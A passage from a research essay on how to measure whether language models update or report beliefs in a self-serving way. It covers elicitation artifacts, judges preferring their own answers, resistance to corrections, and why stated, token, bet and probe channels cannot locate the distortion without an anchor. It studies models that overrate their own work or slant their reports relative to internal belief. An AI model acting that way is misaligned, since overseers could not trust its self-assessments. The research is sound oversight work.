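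A single interruption would be unreliable because a model's answer can change and soon change back. Datta and colleagues found about three of these brief flips per run on multiple-choice and numerical questions, and filtered them out by counting a new answer only once it had lasted for several sentences. Evenly spaced interruptions could also miss the decisive moment. In Scalena and colleagues' experiments, it came 13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning for a Gemma 4 model and 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. The test would also need many runs, since a model may reach different beliefs each time it reasons about the same prompt.

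*Reasoning Theater* (2026), which also uses forced answers, notes that the model can combine information from the earlier text while it produces the answer, so a forced answer can reflect more than what the model believed when it was interrupted. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) instead converts the model's activations into probabilities for the answer, but cautions that in mathematical problems this may measure commitment to an answer token rather than knowledge of the solution. A probe for the interruption test should therefore predict whether the quantity exceeds the threshold, not which number the model is about to write.

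Kimi K2.5 would be a good first model to test, because its gap grew during reasoning and its weights are public. However, Kimi models' outputs often mention that the Donation Bet looks like a test, and an explicit note to that effect reduced the bias in almost every model given one. In a self-serving version, the estimate could determine which of two AI models the user's employer will buy. The tested model would be one of the two in the self condition and neither in the matched control.

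## When is an asymmetry produced by the way the belief was elicited?

Even when a researcher stops a model partway through its reasoning or offers it bets, the resulting numbers depend on how the researcher asked for them. A gap between the self condition and the control may come from the response scale, prompt wording, question difficulty or answer quality. These same features can also hide a real asymmetry.

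### Unequal starting points

A model that sees its own answer is often surer of it than of someone else's, and this difference alone can make its updating look uneven. Suppose a model gives good and bad news the same weight, 0.8, whether the answer is its own or another model's. An adviser who is right 70% of the time then moves its log-odds up or down by 0.8 × 0.847 = 0.68. If the model starts with a probability of 0.80 that its own answer is right and 0.60 that another model's is, the same shift in log-odds changes the two probabilities by different amounts.

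| | Before advice | After agreement | After disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own answer | 0.80 | 0.89 (up 8.7 points) | 0.67 (down 13.0 points) |
| Another model's answer | 0.60 | 0.75 (up 14.7 points) | 0.43 (down 16.8 points) |

After disagreement, the model's confidence falls by 13 points for its own answer and 17 for the other one, which looks like a bias towards its own answer. But subtracting each fall from the corresponding rise gives −4.3 points for its own answer and −2.1 for the other, which suggests a slight bias against its own. In log-odds, the rises and falls for both answers are all the same size, so both apparent biases come from measuring confidence in percentage points.

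Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tried to correct for unequal starting points by dividing each change by the largest change possible in that direction. For the answer that starts at 0.80, a rise of 8.7 points is 44% of the 20 points above, and a fall of 13 points is 16% of the 80 points below. The corrected asymmetry is the difference between these shares, 0.27. For the answer that starts at 0.60, it is 0.09.

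The correction would therefore give this even-handed model a self-serving asymmetry of nearly 0.2. An ideal Bayesian scores zero on this measure only if it starts at 50%. From any other starting point, it seems to favour evidence that moves its estimate further from 50%.

Zeng and Zhang applied the correction to medical forecasts. They gave Qwen3 8B real intensive-care records and its own earlier estimate of the risk that the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They then gave it made-up respiratory readings that were better or worse than the patient's last ones. The first three columns of numbers are in percentage points.

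| Strength of evidence | Rise after worse readings | Fall after better readings | Raw asymmetry | Corrected asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 16.43 | 11.66 | 4.78 | −0.030 |
| Moderate | 30.86 | 18.72 | 12.14 | 0.061 |
| Strong | 45.21 | 25.55 | 19.65 | 0.158 |

The model had no stake in these patients, but the results show how much the measured asymmetry depends on the choice of scale. The correction reverses the asymmetry for subtle evidence but leaves some of it for moderate and strong evidence. Zeng and Zhang conclude that the model responds more strongly when a patient gets worse. The corrected figures can't establish this on their own, because an ideal reasoner would also have a nonzero score.

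Zeng and Zhang divided the cases into four groups by the model's earlier risk estimate. For strong evidence, the corrected asymmetry was 0.324 in the group with the lowest estimates and between 0.036 and 0.067 in the others. A low starting estimate should push an ideal Bayesian's score below zero, so the correction probably didn't cause the 0.324.

Unequal evidence is a more likely cause of the asymmetry. The strong readings changed oxygen saturation by 7 percentage points and supplemental oxygen by 4 litres a minute, but only within physiological limits. A patient with a saturation of 97% on one litre a minute can get worse by the full amount, to 90% and five litres, but can improve only to 100% and no supplemental oxygen. Low-risk patients probably have the least room to improve, and they show the largest asymmetry.

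Ordinary feedback on a model's work can also produce an asymmetry without bias. A reviewer who writes "looks good" provides much weaker evidence than one who points out a specific bug, so a model that reacts more to the bug report needn't be biased against its own code. Using an adviser with a stated accuracy avoids this problem, because agreement and disagreement should then shift the log-odds by equal amounts in opposite directions.

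Researchers can deal with unequal starting points by fitting the regression in log-odds and also estimating the weight on the prior. They can also compare only questions on which the model starts with the same confidence in both conditions, but this selection can bias the result. Suppose a model usually states about 0.80 for its own answers, and the researcher selects questions where it stated 0.60. Some of those low figures will be random dips, so the model would state a higher number if asked again, even without any evidence. After disagreement, this rebound cancels part of the fall in confidence and looks like stubbornness. Asking for the starting confidence twice solves the problem if the researcher uses one reading to select the questions and the other as the prior.

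### Wording and response format

Rewording a question can change a model's stated confidence by as much as a plausible self-serving bias would. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) took 99 trivia questions that DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 had already answered. They kept each answer fixed and asked for the model's confidence again with two different prompts. One was a paraphrase, and the other asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from 1.

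In Meyer and colleagues' results, the scores changed by an average of 0.043 to 0.084, depending on the model and the prompt. Between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8, which a system might use to decide which answers to show without checking. In the running example, the model's confidence in its own answer after disagreement is 0.085 too high compared with the control. However, Meyer and colleagues averaged absolute changes, so some of the rises and falls would cancel in a comparison between conditions.

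A particularly useful check is to ask the model for the probability that its answer is wrong, as well as the probability that it is right. A model that habitually writes high numbers about its own work would give a high number to both questions. Subtracting the probability of error from one, then averaging the result with the probability of being right, would remove most of the effect of this habit but not the effect of an inflated belief.

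Stated confidence seems to depend more on how the prompt asks for confidence than on how it asks for an answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compares changes to the request for an answer with changes to the request for confidence, such as replacing "probability" with "certainty" or using a different scale. On its measure of stability, stated confidence scored 0.986 when the request for an answer changed and 0.913 when the request for confidence changed.

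Changing the response scale doesn't reliably remove rounding and ceilings either. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that models' answers still clustered near the top when the scale ran from 60 to 100 instead of 0 to 100. A scale from 0 to 20 gave better results than the usual one, perhaps because it matches the coarse steps in which models state confidence.

A new format can also introduce errors. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compared asking for a single probability with asking for five estimates and a weight for each. In one test, the prompt stated that an outcome had happened and asked how likely it was, so the answer should have been close to 100%. Asking for five estimates increased the average error by 10.7 points in gpt-oss-120b but reduced it by 4.2 points in Claude Sonnet 5.5.

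In a later experiment, Jhang measured the effect of asking the model for weights separately from the effect of using them. Asking for weights raised three measures of error by 2.1 to 3.9 points. Using those weights to average the estimates, instead of counting all the estimates equally, changed the errors by less than 0.1 points. So the errors rose almost entirely because the request changed the estimates that the model wrote.

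An instruction added to a prompt as a precaution can change the size of the effect under study. *AfriSyCo* (2026) measures how much more often models choose a suggested answer when the prompt asserts it firmly. Telling the models to verify the answer independently made them choose it less often on average, but increased this difference from 20.5 to 40.2 percentage points. Even if a researcher adds such an instruction to both the self condition and the control, the asymmetry may differ from the one users would encounter without it.

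A placebo comparison would help show how much the wording matters. If crediting an answer to one unrelated model instead of another changes confidence by five points, a five-point gap between "your answer" and "another model's answer" is weak evidence of self-favouritism.

### Why paraphrases should count as a random sample

Researchers usually want to draw conclusions about more than the exact sentences they typed. The statistical analysis should then treat the wordings as a sample from all the ways a user could ask, just as it treats the questions as a sample of possible questions. Statisticians call such a variable a random factor. If each wording gets the same number of answers, the uncertainty in the average effect has two parts:

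variance of the average = (variance between wordings) / (number of wordings) + (variance between answers) / (total number of answers)

Collecting more answers reduces only the sampling error, which is why 1,000 answers to each of three wordings didn't settle the dispute over Claude's forecasts about the AI bubble.

*AfriSyCo* shows how much a measured effect can depend on wording. The effect of firm assertion was 42.5 points with one family of wordings, 28.5 with another and 20.1 with a third. An interval that allows for variation between the families runs from 20.7 to 42.0, much wider than one that ignores it. Even this may be too narrow, because there are only three families. The standard formula for three independent measurements gives an average of 30.4 points and a 95% interval from about 2 to 58. If the effects of 20 wordings varied by the same amount, the interval would extend only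 about five points either side of the average.

In a test of self-serving bias, researchers should write the paraphrases before seeing any results and use each one in both conditions. They would then calculate the residual asymmetry for each paraphrase and count it as one measurement. If a wording raises confidence equally in both conditions, its effect cancels out, so only wordings that change the difference between conditions add uncertainty. The result applies only to wordings like those in the sample, so using 20 near-copies of one sentence would give false reassurance.

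### Better answers and harder questions

In many studies of self-preference, a model chooses between its own answer and a competitor's. The answers differ in content as well as authorship, so a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a judge's choices with "gold judgements", the votes of a panel of three other models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) on the same pairs of answers. It measures bias as the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred its own answer minus the share in which the panel preferred the judge's answer.

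Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B in 52.3% of comparisons. The panel preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5%, so by this measure Qwen underrated itself by 2.2 points. Qwen looks slightly self-serving if its judgements are compared with Llama's instead, because Llama preferred Qwen's answers in 50.0%.

The panel is an imperfect standard. In a check on 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models, the panel agreed with human annotators on 74. Their overall results were closer. The panel preferred the larger model in 66% of cases, and the humans preferred it in 63%.

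Small models seemed far more biased than large ones. When Qwen2.5 models judged their own answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B, the 0.5-billion-parameter model had a bias score of 41.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter model had a score of 2.1. But a judge that can't tell good answers from bad will choose its own about half the time. If the panel preferred a model's answers in only 8.3% of comparisons, guessing alone would give that model a score of 41.7.

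Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for poor judgement. They selected questions on which the judge's answer was wrong or worse than a competitor's, and measured the probability that the judge voted for its own answer anyway. They then replaced the judge's answer with one from a third model that had also lost to the competitor, and measured the probability again. The judge wrote neither answer in the second comparison, so a vote for the worse one can't be self-preference.

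Judges also often voted for the third model's inferior answers. Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, this tendency accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. About half of the individual results lost statistical significance once it was accounted for.

The next table gives some of their results on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests. They used the answers and panel votes that Chen and colleagues released.

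| Judge | Probability of voting for its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest model seems to have been guessing, and shows no self-preference. The larger models vote for their own inferior answers less often, but more of those votes depend on whose answer it is. In these four models, the control reverses the earlier conclusion that self-preference shrinks with size.

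The 89.6% figure understates how common self-preference is. A judge that guesses votes for its own inferior answer half the time, so much of the original total was not evidence of favouritism. The average also combines large effects in opposite directions. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B had a 65.4% probability of voting for its own wrong answers, 23.3 percentage points higher than for other models' wrong answers. On summaries of CNN news stories, GPT-4 was 17.8 percentage points less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for other models'.

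Any asymmetry that remains after this control still needn't come from loyalty, because a model usually finds its own wrong answers convincing, whoever is said to have written them. Kim and Kang didn't tell models who had written an answer, yet the models stated 0.044 more confidence in their own wrong answers than in another model's wrong answers to the same questions. Roytburg and colleagues partly addressed this problem by repeating their analysis using only replacement answers that made the same mistake as the judge. They got similar results, though with more uncertainty.

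Familiar phrasing may explain some of the remaining asymmetry. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same attractive style, the bias score of the version of Llama 3.1 8B without chatbot training fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Kim and Kang found a similar effect in very short answers. Models' stated confidence in a correct answer was 0.114 higher when it appeared in its standard form than in an accepted alternative, and the standard form was usually the one they would have written.

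A preference for familiar phrasing would benefit anyone who writes like the model. To rule out this explanation, researchers should keep the text identical and change only the name attached to it, as in the latitude study.

Errors in the answer key can also make a model look stubborn. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia questions, the answer key listed the tennis player Jimmy Connors as having won ten Grand Slam titles, when he won eight. If an adviser repeated the key's answer and the model stuck with eight, the researcher would record the model as refusing a correction, although it was right. After Meyer and colleagues checked every apparent error by hand, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 86% to 91% and Claude's from 88% to 92%.

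#### A test with corrections that a program can check

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, gave models writing tasks with rules that a program can check, such as including a certain word or using no commas, so that they didn't have to rely on anyone's opinion of quality. They kept drafts that broke a rule, found an edit that the program confirmed would fix the problem without breaking another rule, and asked models whether to accept it. The model that had written the draft decided within the same conversation, and a different model decided in a new one.

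Across 85 drafts by four models, models rejected 15.3% of the good edits to their own drafts, while the other models rejected 20.4%. The gap was −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7). A self-serving model should reject corrections to its own work more often than other models do, which would make the gap positive.

In an earlier pilot, Guey and Bougault showed the models several similar edits for each draft, and the models accepted only about 44% of the good ones. In roughly half of the rejections, the models said that another edit already fixed the problem. The next pilot used one edit per draft, and the acceptance rate was 84%. If the first pilot had tested only the models that wrote the drafts, a researcher might have concluded that models resist correction.

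The main experiment still has a serious confound, which Guey and Bougault acknowledge. The model that wrote the draft and the comparison model also differ in strictness. Rejection rates ranged from 13.7% to 17.5% for the models that wrote the drafts, but from 8.8% to 43.6% for the comparison models. Llama 3.3 70B appeared lenient towards edits of its own drafts, with a gap of −28.2 points, mainly because the comparison models were strict. Strict comparison models could also have hidden a self-serving effect in the average. Using a fresh copy of the same model as the comparison would keep strictness constant.

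With their control, Chen and colleagues still found self-preference in many models. About a tenth of the average effect remained with Roytburg and colleagues' control, and Guey and Bougault detected none with theirs. These results are compatible because judging which of two answers is better depends much more on taste than deciding whether to add a missing word. None of the three studies measured how beliefs change with favourable and unfavourable evidence, so they don't test asymmetric updating directly.

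### Missing an asymmetry that exists

An asymmetry that appears only in stated probabilities looks like biased reporting, but it can also result from measuring the other channels badly.

In the running example, the residual asymmetry is 0.339 in log-odds. Suppose the belief itself has this asymmetry, but the probe's readout moves only 0.3 units for each unit of log-odds. Ridge regression can cause this, because its penalty pulls predictions towards the average. The probe will then show an asymmetry of only 0.10.

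If the standard error is 0.08 for both the stated probabilities and the probe, the stated asymmetry is more than four standard errors from zero, while the probe's is only 1.3. The researcher would report a significant effect only in the stated probabilities, and would wrongly conclude that only the model's reports were biased.

The control can measure the probe's sensitivity. If disagreement about another model's answer moves the stated log-odds by 0.68 but the probe's readout by 0.20, the probe is about 0.3 times as sensitive as the stated log-odds. This assumes that the model reports its confidence in other models' answers faithfully. Dividing the probe's asymmetry by 0.3 corrects for the lower sensitivity and raises the asymmetry to 0.34, but it also raises the standard error to 0.27. The 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.86, which includes both no asymmetry and an asymmetry more than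 twice the stated one.

The sensitivity of a confidence measure can also change during a conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) compares several measures before and after an attempt to persuade the model. Before the attempt, stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.564, while the likelihood of the answer, a probe and P(True) all scored about 0.85. Afterwards, stated confidence rose to 0.729 and likelihood fell to 0.630. Stated confidence can therefore be the weaker measure, and testing a measure on the model's first answer doesn't show how well it works after a persuasion attempt.

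Bets can miss an asymmetry if the odds offered are too far apart. The cautious model in the earlier example accepts bets on its own answer that break even at probabilities up to 0.47, and up to 0.38 in the control. If the researcher offers only bets that break even at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, the model accepts the first and declines the other two in both conditions, so its choices don't show that its beliefs differ.

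#### Testing for equivalence

To claim that a channel has no asymmetry, researchers need an equivalence test, because a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that there is no effect. Before collecting data, they choose the smallest asymmetry that would matter. If the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that distance of zero on either side, they can conclude that any asymmetry is too small to matter. This check is the same as rejecting larger asymmetries in each direction at the 5% level.

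For the running example, a reasonable limit would be 0.17, half the stated asymmetry. A rescaled probe reading of 0.03 with a standard error of 0.05 passes, because its 90% interval runs from −0.05 to 0.11, within the permitted range of −0.17 to 0.17. No reading from the weak probe could pass, because its interval is 0.88 wide and the permitted range is only 0.34 wide. Reducing the weak probe's standard error from 0.27 to 0.05 would take about 28 times as many questions.

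Jhang set equivalence limits in advance, at five percentage points for most outcomes measured as probabilities. Of 45 planned tests, 33 found no significant effect, and Jhang states that these results don't establish equivalence. Guey and Bougault's result doesn't establish equivalence within five points either, because its 90% interval would run from about −11.6 to +1.4 points. That interval would rule out author models rejecting good edits five points more often than the comparison models, but the differences in strictness make even that conclusion unsafe.

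Researchers also need to test the difference between the stated and probed asymmetries directly. Suppose the stated asymmetry is 0.34 with a standard error of 0.08, and the rescaled probe gives 0.10 with a standard error of 0.15. Only the stated asymmetry is significant, but the difference between the two is 0.24, with a standard error of 0.17 if the errors are independent, so it could easily be due to chance. A researcher would need both a clear difference and a probe result that passes the equivalence test to say that the asymmetry appears only in the stated probabilities.

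## Can one hidden belief account for all four channels?

Suppose a researcher has avoided every artifact, measured each channel precisely, and found a clear asymmetry in the stated probabilities but none in the probe. This would mean that the model's belief is even-handed and only its reports are slanted, provided that a single belief lies behind all the model's outputs and the probe measures that belief correctly when the model judges its own work. Recent evidence supports a single belief in the strongest models. But no amount of data from the four channels can show that the probe, or any other channel, is free of its own slant.

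### What would count as a belief?

In the version of interpretationism that Smolin and Wilder quote from the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman, a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) starts from superficialism, a related view that belief depends on stable patterns in outward behaviour and not on how the system is built.

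Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside the model instead. They accept that behaviour can be enough to attribute beliefs to people. But a language model only produces text, it may have no preferences, and nobody can really pay it for winning a bet. However, researchers can read and edit all of its activations and restart it from the same state as often as they like. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false, or with a degree of confidence, and that the model uses to decide what to write.

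They set four requirements for such a tag, each a matter of degree. *Accuracy* means that the tag is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. *Coherence* means that it obeys the rules of probability, stays the same when someone rephrases the sentence, and covers combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". *Uniformity* means that one method of decoding the tag works across subjects, from cities to numbers. *Use* means that the model relies on the tag. For example, if researchers push the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should give worse advice about going out in the rain.

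No single requirement is enough. In Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier study, for example, the probes were over 80% accurate on common facts but only 40% to 60% accurate once statements were negated. Coherence doesn't isolate truth either, because a probe could instead be tracking "most Westerners believe this", which can follow much the same logical pattern.

The accuracy requirement is hard to apply to self-serving beliefs, which are inaccurate by definition. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest finding the representation on questions with settled answers, then using it to look for false beliefs elsewhere. For self-serving beliefs, this works only if the same decoding still applies when the model judges itself. They report weak evidence against such uniformity, since the direction that represents truth seems to differ between positive and negative statements about cities. If negation can change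 how the model represents truth, telling the model that it wrote an answer might do so too.

Their requirements also concern beliefs at a single moment. They set no standards for how a belief should change during a conversation, so a representation could meet all four requirements and still respond unevenly to good and bad news.

A sceptic would say there is no common state to find. Yamin and colleagues raise the possibility that a stated probability is just another piece of text, with no connection to the model's other outputs or decisions. Some critics, including Murray Shanahan, argue that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for reproducing, but people still track the truth in some areas.

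If the sceptic is right, it makes no sense to ask whether models believe their self-serving judgements. The asymmetry in what a model states would be separate from the asymmetry in how it bets, and developers would have to fix each one on its own. The distinction between biased updating and biased reporting would also disappear, because both require a belief.

Some researchers avoid the issue by how they define belief. *BASIL* (2025), a study of sycophancy, uses "belief" for the probability that a prompt elicits and assumes nothing about internal states. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) treats the model's next-token probabilities as its internal belief. If the probabilities a model writes favour its own answers but its token probabilities don't, its belief is biased under the *BASIL* definition but not under the other.

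### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested whether a common state exists in the interpretationist sense. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

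For each case, they collected 16 answers from separate prompts. One was a numerical probability, and two were ratings on five-point scales. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet that the patient has the disease. They then looked for a single number z, between 0 and 1, that could account for all 16 answers to a case. For the decisions, their equation was:

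log-odds of saying yes to decision j = α_j + β_j × log-odds(z)

Here α_j is how readily the model says yes to decision j, and β_j is how strongly that decision depends on the belief. Smolin and Wilder estimated these constants from one set of cases. For new cases, they inferred z from the three probability judgements and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the judgements.

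The predictions were scored by concordance, the chance that the equation ranks two cases in the right order. Guessing would give 0.5. Concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 for the strongest models and much lower for weaker ones. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one barely improved the predictions.

In the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers together. For example, if the other answers together gave a concordance of 0.90, where chance is 0.50, the stated probability alone would give more than 0.86. This supports using stated probabilities to measure belief, at least when the model has no stake in the question.

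However, some of this success doesn't require a belief. An older patient with diabetes and high blood pressure is more likely to have kidney disease, so answers from 16 unrelated systems would also rise and fall together if each system read the patient's details competently. Smolin and Wilder could check this by taking each of the 16 answers from a different model. If the concordance stayed the same, the common factor would be the patient rather than anything within one model.

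Another of their experiments partly answers this objection. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for judgements after each one. About half the variance in the stated probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the judgement. Answers that followed the same reasoning also generally predicted one another better than answers that followed different reasoning about that case. The patient's details were identical, so they cannot explain this improvement. But the model could see its reasoning when it answered, so the common factor may have been the text and not a hidden state.

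Two copies of a model can reach different beliefs about the same case, so it may be better to attribute a belief to a particular conversation than to the model. This fits Lehr and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o favoured whichever identity the prompt gave it.

#### The same decision in different words

Smolin and Wilder also presented the same decision in different ways. They told a model to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least 33.3%, told it that missing a case was twice as bad as screening a healthy patient, or told it that a bet on the disease would win two points or lose one. A model that maximizes its expected score should make the same choice each time.

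Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to say yes to an equivalent decision worded differently. This effect was largely absent in the strongest model. But even in weaker models, decisions in all three wordings varied with the same inferred number. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief but don't hold them directly as probabilities.

None of these experiments gave the models a stake in the answer, and none used token log-probabilities or probes. Concordance depends only on ranking, so, like the sufficiency and monotonicity tests, it would miss a constant inflation of the model's judgements about its own work. A single number could therefore account for a model's answers almost perfectly without showing whether the model's belief or its reports are self-serving.

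### Evidence against a tidy belief

Freedman and Toni studied whether models can identify what drives their choices. They had four families of small models choose between two options, such as drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither option was better on every attribute. They fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices to estimate the weight of each attribute, then used the regression to predict choices on new problems. They also asked the models to name the attribute that had mattered most.

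The regression predicted 80.4% of the new choices. In 61.0% of cases, the models named the attribute that was most influential in the regression. Freedman and Toni conclude that the models' choices follow a consistent pattern, but the models have only limited verbal access to it.

Both halves of that conclusion need qualifying. When the regression predicted the wrong choice, the named attribute could hardly match, because it would normally favour the other option, so the match could be as high as 76% among the correctly predicted choices. But usually only one or two attributes favoured the chosen option, so naming any of them would often match by luck. If the ratings were drawn evenly and the models chose the option that was better on more attributes, picking at random among the attributes that favoured it would match about 59% of the time.

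The results don't contradict Smolin and Wilder's, because knowing how confident you are is different from knowing why. A model could state its confidence accurately and bet consistently with it, yet be unable to report that seeing its own name had raised that confidence. Its self-serving judgement would then be sincere, and asking it to explain itself would not reveal the bias.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) challenges the idea of one hidden belief more directly. It reports that the probabilities models give in separate conversations often break the rules of probability. For example, the probabilities of all possible outcomes may not add up to 100%, or the same event may get a different probability when described differently. Within a single conversation, stronger models mostly followed the rules.

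That could mean that a model forms a stable belief during the conversation. It could also mean that the model matches its new numbers to its earlier ones, which would make its answers coherent even if it had no such belief.

How a model updates also depends on how researchers have it use the evidence. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several methods in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, and others seemed to follow a rule of thumb the model had learned. The rule of thumb often led to better results on the task than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen, Jörke and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are wrong. If so, calculating correctly from those assumptions gives a bad answer.

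A test of self-serving bias should therefore include some questions whose right answers are known independently of the model. Judging the model only against its own stated assumptions is not enough, because a departure from Bayes' rule could be a sensible correction.

### Why four channels cannot locate the distortion

Smolin and Wilder's approach extends naturally to self-serving judgements, but the extension has a problem that more data cannot fix. The derivation below uses made-up numbers and does not come from their work or any other study of language models.

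Let b be the model's belief, in log-odds, that another model's answer is right. Each channel j turns this belief into a reading:

reading in the control = α_j + β_j × b

Now credit the same answer to the model itself. This may shift the belief by δ, and it may also add a slant η_j to the channel:

reading in the self condition = α_j + β_j × (b + δ) + η_j

In these equations, δ is a shift in belief and β_j is a channel's sensitivity. They are not the weights on the prior and the news from the earlier regression. Subtracting the control leaves the gap that the researcher observes:

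gap in channel j = β_j × δ + η_j

Suppose that the true shift in belief is larger by some amount c, and that the slant in each channel is smaller by β_j × c. The gap becomes:

β_j × (δ + c) + (η_j − β_j × c) = β_j × δ + η_j

The two terms containing c cancel in every channel, so very different combinations of belief and slant produce the same data. Four channels give four observed gaps but five unknowns, and a fifth channel would add one of each. More questions and paraphrases would make the gaps more precise, but c could still take any value.

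The same algebra applies to uneven updating. The gap is then the residual asymmetry in a channel, δ is the residual asymmetry in the belief, and η_j is the asymmetry the channel adds.

Suppose a researcher finds the following results. Each channel's sensitivity is how far it moves in the control, relative to how far the stated probability moves in response to the same evidence.

| | Stated probability | Token log-probability | Bets | Linear probe |
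|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (β_j) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Observed gap | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Gap divided by sensitivity | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0 |

If a shift in belief explained everything, the last row would contain the same number four times. It doesn't, so at least one channel must have a slant of its own. But to find out which, the researcher has to assume that some channel is unaffected by whose answer the model is judging. Each choice leads to a different conclusion:

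| Channel assumed unaffected | Shift in belief (δ) | Slant in stated probability | Slant in token log-probability | Slant in bets | Slant in probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability or bets | 0.34 | 0 | −0.11 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Token log-probability | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.07 | −0.06 |
| Linear probe | 0 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0 |

All three rows fit the observed gaps equally well. In the top row, the model overrates its own answers, but the probe fails to detect this bias. In the bottom row, the model's belief is unbiased, but all its outputs are biased.

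Applying Smolin and Wilder's equations unchanged to self-related questions would hide this choice. The equations set the scale of z by requiring the stated probability to equal z on average. That is harmless for their purpose, but here it would mean assuming that the stated probability has no slant.

If all four numbers in the last row of the first table agreed, a shift in belief would be the simplest explanation, because separate slants would match the four sensitivities only by coincidence. However, a slant shared by all the channels, as discussed earlier, could produce the same pattern. Before calling that a change of belief, Herrmann and Levinstein would want to know whether the affected representation is the one that tracks truth.

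### The same problem in school tests

Test designers have studied this problem for decades. Suppose one group of students does worse than another on a maths test. The first group may know less maths, or something else, such as unfamiliar vocabulary, may make some questions harder for them. If every question could be unfair, we cannot tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

A test has *measurement invariance* if students with the same ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly, whichever group they belong to. A question that breaks this rule shows *differential item functioning*. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the same algebra for tests. If you add a constant to the difference in ability between two groups, and subtract that constant times each question's sensitivity to ability from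 the question's unfairness, the distribution of answers stays the same.

In a test of self-serving bias, the two groups are the model's own answers and another model's answers. The hidden ability is the belief, and the test questions are the channels.

The usual solution is to choose *anchor items*, questions the designers already know to be fair, and use them to compare the groups. If an anchor is actually unfair, fair questions are more likely to look unfair and unfair ones are harder to detect. *Anchor Point Selection* notes that researchers haven't settled how many anchors to use or how to choose them.

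Chen, Li and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need a known anchor. Among the explanations that fit the data, it picks the one with the smallest total unfairness, ignoring signs. If all the questions are equally sensitive, this gives the right answer whenever more than half of them are fair.

In the example above, the slants add up to 0.21 if the belief has shifted by 0.34, 0.27 if it has shifted by 0.20, and 0.67 if it has not shifted. The total is smallest for a shift of 0.34, so by this method we would choose that shift and conclude that the belief is distorted.

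That would be a risky conclusion, because three of the four channels are outputs that the same training may have slanted. If so, most of the channels are like unfair questions on a test, and the method will attribute their slant to the belief. This problem is less likely on a test with 50 questions, which may well have only a few unfair ones.

### Each account of belief suggests an anchor

The choice of anchor depends partly on what the researcher means by belief. The definition in *BASIL* makes the stated probability the anchor, and the one in *From Drift to Coherence* favours token probabilities. Decision theory supports using bets, provided the model has no separate preference for betting on itself. Herrmann and Levinstein's account supports using the probe, provided it works on the model's own answers.

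An interpretationist would choose the estimate of the belief that predicts the model's behaviour most accurately and simply, without privileging any one channel. This is similar to choosing the smallest total slant. A sceptic would report only the four gaps and refuse to estimate δ. Smolin and Wilder's results count against that refusal for strong models, where one number predicts many different answers.

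Choosing an anchor is partly a matter of definition, but it also depends on an assumption that can be false. The greeting test for probes and the high-stakes test for bets, both described earlier, could each rule out an anchor.

The earlier question about whether Ban Pa Sak lies north of a third city might be a better anchor. But if the model infers which reply supports its earlier answer, a habit of defending "my answer" could still affect what it says, so this anchor would also need testing.

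A researcher who can't defend any particular anchor can make the weaker assumption that at least one of the four channels is unaffected. Then δ must equal one of the four values of gap divided by sensitivity. In the example, it must be 0, 0.20 or 0.34, so the belief is either unbiased or biased in the model's favour. If all four values were clearly positive, the researcher could conclude that the belief was distorted without knowing which channel to trust.

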